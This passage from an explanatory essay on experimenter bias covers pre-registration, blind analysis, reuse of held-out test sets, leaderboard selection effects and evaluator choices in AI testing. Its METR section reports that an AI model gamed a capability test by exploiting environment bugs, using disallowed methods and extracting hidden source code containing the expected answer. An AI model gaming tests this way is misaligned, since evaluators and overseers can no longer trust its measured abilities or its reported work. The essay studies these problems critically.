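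Their tables suggest that a change in what the trials measured may also explain some of the fall. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged the treatment by a measurement such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can lower blood pressure without preventing any deaths, so a treatment is less likely to succeed in a trial that counts deaths, strokes and heart attacks. But this can't explain most of the fall, because successes also dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among the trials that counted illness or death.

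Even so, the comparison can't show that registration was the cause, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. It covers only 55 trials, and the registered trials are all the later ones. Ordinary heart care improved over the same period, so a new treatment had less room to improve outcomes. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

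### Positive results in psychology

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers drawn at random. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A success rate of 96% is hard to believe. Even if every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true, and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a common target, only 80% of the studies would succeed. Many psychology studies have a smaller chance. Researchers or journals must be filtering out failures, or researchers must be adjusting their analyses until their studies succeed.

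Scheel and colleagues think that registered reports reduce one or both of these problems, but their comparison can't separate the two, because a registered report both fixes the analysis and guarantees publication. Researchers may also prefer the format for claims they already doubt, which would lower the success rate without any change in honesty or method.

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, tried to isolate the effect of pre-registering a plan. They left out registered reports and paired 193 ordinary pre-registered studies with 193 papers on related topics, from the same years, that mentioned no registration. They predicted that the pre-registered studies would contain fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but the data supported none of these predictions. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, and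 their researchers had more often calculated beforehand how many participants they needed.

Van den Akker and colleagues also describe two earlier comparisons, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues, that counted registered reports and ordinary pre-registered studies together. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviews 515 papers that look for links between brain measurements and psychological traits, and counts a paper as positive if at least one link was significant.

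| Comparison | Positive results with a registered plan | Positive results without one |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues, both formats | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, both formats | 64% | 79% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, papers that mention pre-registration | 81% | 97% |

The gap is widest for registered reports alone, and van den Akker and colleagues found no gap without them. This suggests that the journal's promise to publish explains much of the difference, since it removes the reward for a positive result as well as some of the means of producing one. However, none of these studies assigned researchers to pre-register, and the brain review includes only 26 pre-registered papers. Van den Akker and colleagues could also study only published papers. If journals reject negative results as readily from pre-registered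 studies as from others, the pre-registered papers they publish will look much like the rest of the literature.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

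### Departures that nobody mentions

Pre-registration can restrain researchers only if they follow the plan or admit that they have not. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked this for every article with a pre-registration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans, but Claesen and colleagues had to set 11 aside because they could not tell which document was final or because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

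Researchers compared 27 pre-registered plans with the published studies on six points, including the hypothesis, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis. Two studies followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every departure. The remaining 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose. The most common were in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion rules (12 studies), both of which let an analyst steer a result.

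These figures are a poor measure of bias, because Claesen and colleagues counted trivial and serious departures alike and did not check whether any departure changed a conclusion. One team, for example, had planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and reported the error. When shown the findings, some of the original researchers explained that a reviewer had asked for the change, and others had thought a detail too minor to report. The count may also be too low in places, because vague plans are hard to violate and Claesen and colleagues gave them the benefit of the doubt.

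Later checks elsewhere found similar problems. Claesen and colleagues cite a review that found undisclosed departures from the plan in 65% of 20 gambling studies. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of those assessed, had followed their plan or disclosed every departure.

Researchers have a reason not to disclose departures from a pre-registered plan. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of those who had never pre-registered a study worried that departing from the plan would damage the study's credibility, and 17% of those who had pre-registered said this had happened to them.

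A pre-registered plan can help readers even when the researchers don't follow it. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a paper whose results section reads as if the experiment had worked as planned. By comparing the paper with the registered plan, the blogger concluded that the reported successes did not come from the planned analysis.

### Shuffled outcomes

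Many of these departures were responses to the data, and an analyst can make such changes safely while blind. In a 2015 comment in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to borrow blind analysis from physics. They developed the case for psychology in a book chapter (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2017), which begins with the field's recent problems with fabricated data, prominent findings that other laboratories could not reproduce, and analyses that researchers had adjusted until they gave a significant result.

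Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019) proposed a way for psychologists to use blind analysis, which they summarised in *Flexible Yet Fair* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They mainly object that pre-registration treats every change made after seeing the data as equally suspect, whether the researcher was hunting for significance or choosing a model that suits the data. Their method needs at least two people, a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who plans the analysis.

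The way to disguise the data depends on the study's design. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether IQ predicts mathematics scores among pupils from different schools. The data manager shuffles only the mathematics scores among the pupils, so any link between IQ and mathematics in the shuffled data is due to chance. The analyst can still see how IQ differs between schools, which affects the choice of statistical model. Shuffling IQ instead would destroy that information.

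A data manager can also hide the labels that show which participants belong to which group. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, prefer to shuffle outcomes in experiments, because most checks on whether the experiment worked depend on the labels. If the experimenters meant to make one group anxious, for instance, the analyst can still check whether that group reported more anxiety. When each person takes part under several conditions, they shuffle results only within each person, which preserves differences in overall speed between people. They also keep each person's answers to a multi-part questionnaire together, so that the analyst can test the questionnaire's reliability.

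Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen propose blind analysis for disputes between original researchers and the teams repeating their experiments. The two had worked on a large project to repeat online experiments published between 2015 and 2018. The original researchers could comment on each plan in advance, but they raised many of their objections after seeing the results. They pointed to inattentive participants and coding errors, and some of the errors were real. By then nobody could judge the objections fairly, because everyone knew whether the effect had appeared again. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen suggest sending the original researchers the shuffled data and the finished analysis code before anyone reveals the result. The two sides would still have to discuss beforehand whether the new participants were comparable with the old ones.

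Blinding works well with pre-registration when a plan turns out to need changes. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* used both. The rule is that people's slowest responses predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones. A journal accepted the plan in October 2015. While preparing the analysis on disguised data, one of the researchers found that the plan contradicted itself, and he departed from it slightly to fix this. He registered the final version in May 2016 and only then received the true data. After the unblinding, he found and corrected a small coding error that mislabelled some of the stimuli. The results could not have influenced the first change because he was still blind, but the second has to be justified by arguing that the error was unambiguous, as with late corrections in physics.

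Combining pre-registration with blind analysis also helps researchers who reuse existing data, since they may know a good deal about it before they write a plan. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends that an independent "data guardian" scramble the data, so that researchers can try out their analysis before they register it.

Few researchers have used either method so far. None of the 515 papers in the brain review reported a blind analysis, and only 5% mentioned pre-registration.

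### The Many-Analysts Religion Project

The Many-Analysts Religion Project compared the two methods directly in an experiment. It gave 120 teams the same data, from 10,535 people in 24 countries, and asked them whether religious people report higher well-being and whether this depends on how normal and desirable religion is in their country. Sixty-one teams pre-registered their analysis, and the other 59 planned theirs on a blinded version of the data. All the teams then received the true data.

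The project shows that one data set can be analysed in many defensible ways. In a summary on Bayesian Spectacles, *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, the organisers report that only eight of 99 teams had an estimate and margin of error on the first question that matched another team's, though all 99 found a positive link. On the second question, the differences between analyses changed the answer. Of 101 teams, 66 found a positive effect clearly different from zero and 35 did not, so a researcher who wanted either answer could have found a defensible analysis that gave it.

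Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023), in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, report that blinded teams departed from their plans less often than pre-registered teams, and on fewer points when they did. The estimated chance that a team would depart from its plan was 20% with blinding and 38% with pre-registration. Of the 11 teams that changed their rules for excluding participants, 10 had pre-registered, as had 8 of the 9 teams that changed how they measured religiosity, the main explanatory variable.

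The Bayes factor for this evidence is 71, meaning that the observed departures are 71 times as probable if blinding reduces them as they are if it does not. The organisers' earlier summary gave 11, which is still fairly strong. They had also expected blinding to save time, but the evidence favoured both methods taking about the same time, with a Bayes factor of 13. This result carries extra weight because advocates of blinding had predicted otherwise.

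Fewer departures do not necessarily mean less bias, however. The blinded teams had seen most features of the data before they finished their plans, so their plans were likely to fit better. The figures also rely on teams reporting their own departures, which the psychologists in Claesen and colleagues' sample often failed to do. And the project could not test whether blinding brings teams closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true answers to its questions. It does show that blinding lets researchers plan a more suitable analysis with no clear increase in the time spent.

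### Weak theories and severe tests

Some psychologists doubt that fixing the analysis addresses the main problem. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If a theory is so vague that almost any pattern would fit it, registering a prediction in advance does not make it more informative. They also see no reason why writing a plan should lead anyone to a better theory.

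Devezer and colleagues dispute the usual statistical case for pre-registration, which assumes that researchers can't validly use the same data both to find a hypothesis and to test it. They argue that this is not a general rule, because a calculation can sometimes account for how the researcher used the data. They add that a badly chosen test is still bad after it is registered. In the invented puzzle experiment, for example, the registered comparison of averages could make a useful course look harmful.

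Blinding would have saved that experiment, but it does not address the argument about theory either. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, accepts that psychology needs reforms such as pre-registration but thinks them insufficient. He argues that even if every published finding could be reproduced, psychologists would only be adding more disconnected results to the literature.

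Defenders of pre-registration reply that readers need to know how a researcher arrived at a result before they can judge it. The textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* discusses the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported evidence that people could sense future events. The effect appeared for erotic pictures but not for other kinds. That would be a successful test if Bem had predicted it, but much weaker evidence if he had looked at several kinds of picture and then singled out the one that worked, even though the published numbers would be the same.

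At the usual significance threshold, a test of an effect that does not exist gives a false positive 5% of the time, so a researcher who runs 20 independent tests of such effects has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A significant result on a single outcome named beforehand has therefore passed a much harder test than the best result of 20. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. Registering a plan lets readers see how severe a test was, but doesn't make it severe. In *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, a reply to an earlier version of Szollosi and colleagues' argument, Wagenmakers agreed with most of their points but rejected the conclusion in their title. He also noted that blind analysis is another way to stop researchers from using the same data twice.

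The reply answers the claim that pre-registration is useless, but not the criticism about theory. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) points out that a more specific prediction gives a more severe test. "The course will change people's times" is easy to satisfy, while "the course will save between four and six seconds" could fail in many ways. Researchers can pre-register either prediction, but they need a good theory to make the second.

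## Held-out test sets and repeated use

Machine-learning researchers usually protect a test by splitting their data instead of registering a plan. They develop a model on one part and hold out the rest until the end. Because they don't tune the model on the held-out data, its score there is a fair estimate of how it will do on new data.

Held-out data works much like a blind analysis, because developers can change anything about the model while the test score stays hidden. But a physics team normally unblinds its results once, while a developer can score a new model on the same test every week. Encrypting the questions stops people from reading them, but developers still learn something about the test from each score. Statisticians face a similar problem when they look at a clinical trial's results before the trial ends.

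### The best of 20 variants

A held-out test set gives less protection against overfitting when the developer uses its scores to decide what to do next, such as which version of a model to keep. Looking at a score without acting on it does no harm.

Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model and scores them all on a 500-question test. Each variant has a true accuracy of 50%, meaning that it would get half of an unlimited supply of similar questions right. Chance spreads the scores with a standard deviation of

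√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring variant should therefore score about 54.2%, although it is no better than the others. A developer who publishes that score overstates the model's accuracy by about 4 points, even without altering any answers.

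Real variants are seldom independent, because they often share most of their training and so get many of the same questions right and wrong. If the test happens to contain easy questions, all their scores rise together, and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. The excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two variants' results on the same question. When two variants with 50% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, ρ is 0.8 and the excess falls by more than half.

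| Number of variants | Expected best score, independent variants | Expected best score, variants that match on 90% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 52.5% |

The developer can remove the excess by choosing the winner on one set of questions and scoring it once on another. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so its expected score on the second is 50%. The actual score will still be off by 2 points or so, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This requires a second set of questions, which the developer can use this way only once.

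### Looks that depend on earlier looks

A developer who learns from each score before choosing the next model can inflate the result much faster. Suppose an entrant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 500 yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits 100 lists of random answers, sees each score, and reverses all the answers in any list that scores below half. This brings the average score to about 51.8%. The entrant then answers each question by majority vote among the 100 lists and scores about 64%, compared with 55.6% for the best single list.

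Researchers can do something similar by accident. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst building a program to sort records into two classes. They gave each record 10,000 measured attributes and assigned its class at random, so no program could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new records. The analyst picked the attributes most strongly linked to the class in 10,000 training records, then kept those whose link pointed the same way in 10,000 held-out records. With up to 500 attributes, the program scored 63% on the held-out records. The analyst had followed a common procedure, but using the held-out records to choose the attributes had inflated the score.

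*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, a related overview by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, gives the sample sizes needed to keep every answer accurate. These sizes also imply how the possible error grows with the number of looks, m, at a test with n questions. The table omits constants and, in the last row, a factor that grows slowly with m.

| Kind of look | Possible error grows as | Error after 1,600 looks compared with 100 |
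|---|---|---|
| All looks planned in advance, exact scores | √(log m ÷ n) | 1.3 times |
| Each look may depend on earlier scores, exact scores | √(m ÷ n) | 4 times |
| Each look may depend on earlier scores, noise added to scores | ⁴√m ÷ √n | 2 times |

Choosing the best of 20 variants belongs in the first row, which is why going from 20 to 100 adds so little in the earlier example. The majority-vote trick belongs in the second row. These are worst cases, and a test set will usually stay reliable for longer if the developer isn't exploiting chance patterns in it. But outsiders can't tell whether the developer behind a score was doing so.

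### Adding noise to the score

Noise helps because it hides the quirks of individual questions. Dwork and colleagues borrowed the idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing anyone in it. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing one record barely changes the probability of any output. The parameter ε limits that change to a factor of e^ε, or about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. In a test set each question is a record, and if no single question has much influence on what developers see, they can't fit a model to its quirks.

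Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the developer's access to the held-out data. The developer works freely on the training data and submits a model, and Thresholdout compares the model's scores on the two sets. If the gap is smaller than a threshold, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold so the developer can't work out its exact value.

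In an invented example, the threshold is a gap of 4 points between the training and held-out scores. If a model scores 71% in training and 69% on the held-out data, the developer sees 71%. If it scores 78% and 70%, the developer might see 70.6%, a sign that the model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental features of its training data. Small changes in the held-out score mostly stay hidden, so the developer can't easily chase them.

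When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out records. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes really were weakly linked to the class, and the analyst still found a good model. In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of models that fail the check grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on failures as a weakness and proposes a different method. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) includes methods that rely on the simpler fact that a short enough set of answers can't carry much information about the data.

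Thresholdout resembles KTeV's secret offset in using a random number to obscure the true result. But the offset hid the value and left every shift visible, while Thresholdout shows the approximate result and blurs small changes. A constant offset would not protect the developer with 20 variants, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change which variant scores highest. It protects physicists because they are tempted to reach a particular value, whereas a developer wants the highest one.

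The drawback is lower precision. In the simulation, the threshold was 4 points, so a reported accuracy could be wrong by that much, and a developer comparing two similar models may need a finer answer. The guarantees also need a lot of data. One of the theorems in the overview limits the chance of an error larger than ε to 6 × e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of questions. With 500 questions, the chance of an error above 10 points (ε = 0.1) is at most about 4%. With 10,000 questions, the chance of an error above 3 points (ε = 0.03) is less than 0.1%.

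### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot developers have tested many variants in private and published only one score. Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores that work like chess ratings, so a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

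Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They disclose that most of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. Between January and March 2025 they also collected contests from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which tested them shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because models don't always identify themselves correctly. Developers could see the scores of their private variants and publish only the one they preferred.

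The researchers then submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

The paper's estimate of the overall benefit is less reliable. A summary in the paper puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain in the same simulation, so at least one figure is wrong or the two rest on different assumptions.

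LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the 100-point figure came from a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The response also says that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margins of error, and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for.

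A rough calculation supports the operators' view of the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes, it would score about 22 points too high. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, assumes at least 3,000 votes, but their reply mentions listing models after 2,000. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which is closer to what 1,000 votes would give. An advantage of 13 to 22 points raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50% to 52% or 53%, but it can move the model up several places in a crowded ranking.

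The operators also distinguish luck from real improvement. They argue that a benchmark is meant to help a developer who tests 20 variants find the best one to release. They are right, but choosing the highest score also tends to inflate it. In the 500-question example, suppose the variants' true accuracies also varied, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The winner would then score about 5.9 points above the average variant. Half of that lead would be real, but the published score would still overstate the released model's accuracy by about 3 points.

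New votes correct this over time because users cast them after the developer has made its choice, so they act as fresh held-out data. If a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will bring the excess down to about 6.5. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove it at once. Arena can do this, and according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

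Fresh votes don't help if developers have trained their models on the kind of prompt that users type. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the next month. They also trained three versions of a small model, varying the share of training data that came from the site. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that another AI model judged those contests rather than human voters, so the gain may not carry over to the leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the nearly flat score on the general test suggests that the model adapted to one style of question.

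### What the operators have changed

LMArena rejected the charge that private testing was an unstated policy, pointing to rules published in March 2024 by the group that then ran the site (LMSYS, 2024). Those rules did cover unreleased models, but LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several variants. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* did so by mid-2025. Pre-release testing was common by then, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests alongside about 400 public models.

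Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the site has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The operators had first proposed this only for developers testing more than ten variants at once. They also publish a list of retired models. They used to show high-scoring models more often, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that they now usually show public models equally often.

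When Meta released Llama 4, its entry on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to voters. The operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. Another change addresses this problem by requiring developers who release a model early through the site to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release to the public.

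Singh and colleagues also asked the operators to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit each developer to about three at a time. The operators have done neither. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants, limited only by the site's capacity, and receive the results privately. The preliminary mark does not show how many variants a developer tried, so readers who want to correct a new score for selection don't know whether it was the best of two or the best of 27.

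## Where evaluators' choices change AI results

A developer can change a result by testing 27 private variants and publishing the best score. Evaluators can also change a result by choosing how to test a single model. They run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, often to compare it with a danger threshold, and alignment evaluations to find out whether it behaves as its developers intend. In both, they work under the conditions that led Dunnington to hide his angle: they settle many details while the scores are coming in, and they often have an opinion about how the test should turn out.

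### Choices made with the score in view

Many of these choices appear in *Best Practice*, a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Much of the guide concerns elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and tuning to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators reword the instructions, set how long the model may reason before it answers, and build a harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. They try one version, look at the score, and try another. The network tells evaluators to make these adjustments using different questions from those they report on, and says that failing to do so is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

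Evaluators also choose how to turn answers into a score. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often let it try several times and combine the attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt and gets five attempts per task. Its expected score is 30% if the evaluator averages all attempts, 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if one success is enough to count a task as solved, and 16% if most attempts must succeed. All three rules are legitimate, but an evaluator who sees the scores before choosing a rule can choose the one that gives the score they prefer.

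Evaluators also choose which failures to investigate and which runs to leave out. A run can fail because the model lacks the ability, but also because the software crashed, the model misread the instructions, or the company hosting the model served a degraded version of it. The network advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly of failed or odd runs, and to investigate when their scores differ substantially from the developer's published ones. This is a good way to find faults, but it can also lead to stopping bias, because a wrong score that matches the developer's gets less checking.

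Pre-registration fixes only some of an evaluator's choices. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute, a British government body, prepares before it gets access to a new model. Staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the headline statements they expect to make, but they work out the final prompts, software set-up and settings once they have the model. These later choices influence the score most, and staff make them after writing down the headline they expect.

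### Which answer is welcome

The score an evaluator hopes for depends on how it will be used. A company launching a model wants it to do well on tests of coding and reasoning. When the same company prepares a safety case, an argument that the model is safe enough to release, it would rather see a low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, because a score above the danger threshold could mean a delay or expensive safeguards.

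A company that wants a high score on an evaluation gains by trying one more prompt, while a company that wants a low score gains by stopping early. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers' safety plans assume, without saying so, that a model is unlikely to be dangerous if evaluators can't get it to do the test tasks. Weak elicitation then produces a false negative, and a low score looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or the evaluators failed to bring it out.

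Even evaluators with no stake in the model may check some results more closely than others. In a testing scheme the AI Security Institute was piloting, staff started with quick automated tests. If those gave concerning or surprising results, staff moved on to more intensive tests, which could take several weeks. This puts limited effort where it is most likely to matter. But if a quick test misses a dangerous ability, the result looks reassuring, and staff may never run the thorough test that would have found it. The institute listed this risk among its open questions.

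### Runs in which the model cheats

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models can work on their own, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

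METR therefore had to decide how to count those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest because each counts cheating runs differently. Counting a cheating run as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have done honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

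A marketing department would prefer the 270-hour figure, and someone writing a safety case would prefer 11.3 hours. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Its standard rule for counting cheating predates the test, so METR did not invent it to get a low number. But the rule doesn't specify which runs count as cheating, and METR says the result also depends heavily on detection. Evaluators who wanted a low figure would have a reason to search the successful runs harder for cheating.

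METR still had to judge the risk, and it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. It based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. Using that evidence was reasonable, and METR was open about it, but the conclusion then depends more on what METR already had reason to expect than on what it measured.

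OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Two set-ups for the same puzzles

The harness alone can change a score by more than a third of the scale. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter.

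The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize ran both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
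|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The published 99.9% is the best of six scores, but picking the best hardly matters here because the lowest is 96.7%. The harness matters far more. The model scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

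OpenAI had drawn attention to the harness two months earlier because it doubted a score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff members write that they were "puzzled" when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They read through its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the record of a game grew, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When they ran it with the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

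The diagnosis is convincing because it identifies a mechanism and because the fix also cut the model's output to a sixth as many tokens (chunks of text). The investigation began because a score was lower than expected. The two staff members say that low scores on other public benchmarks had surprised them before, and that they had then traced those scores to a generic harness. A harness that made a model look better than it is would be less likely to surprise the model's developer.

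According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that the official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that comparisons between models are fair. ARC Prize now says that the standard harness measures how models compare under identical conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. It will report both from now on, with labels.

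People sometimes repeat scores without saying which harness produced them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% with the adapter spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

### Checking failures and checking passes

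Tests contain mistakes too, and evaluators usually find them by asking why a model failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model sees a description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

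They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. Another 26 had tests for features that the description left out, and 7 had other faults.

Auditing only the failures will nearly always raise the score. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 problems, but the tests wrongly rejected 20 correct answers and wrongly accepted 20 incorrect ones. Its measured and true scores are both 80%. If evaluators check only the failures, they will count 20 more answers as correct and report 84%. If they check only the passes, they will report 76%. Both totals are wrong even though each correction is valid, as it was in the laboratories that checked only surprising results.

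The score usually rises even if evaluators drop the flawed problems instead of regrading them. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, or 80%, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. Without those 82, it passes 369 of 418, or 88%. Dropping the flawed problems would lower the score only if the model did better on them than on the rest.

OpenAI had good reasons to review the problems that a strong model kept failing. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. Faulty tests that reject good answers are most likely to turn up among these problems, so reviewing them first saves a lot of expensive labour.

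OpenAI also questioned some of the passes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that the model had seen them before. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so all three had seen part of the test during training. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark rather than use the audit to claim a higher score, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

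A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. Software screened the problems using the tests and the models' attempts, then engineers and AI agents reviewed those it flagged. Many of the faults make good answers fail, but some tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found this second fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's problems, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. OpenAI would have missed much of it by reviewing only failures. The company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

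None of these cases proves experimenter's bias. METR and ARC Prize published the competing figures side by side, and OpenAI gave up a benchmark on which its models did well. But the cases do show how much an evaluator's choices can change a result. Klein and Roodman worried about cuts that each shifted a count by 1%, while a single defensible choice changed these AI results by 36 percentage points or by a factor of 20.

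### Sabotage in branching conversations

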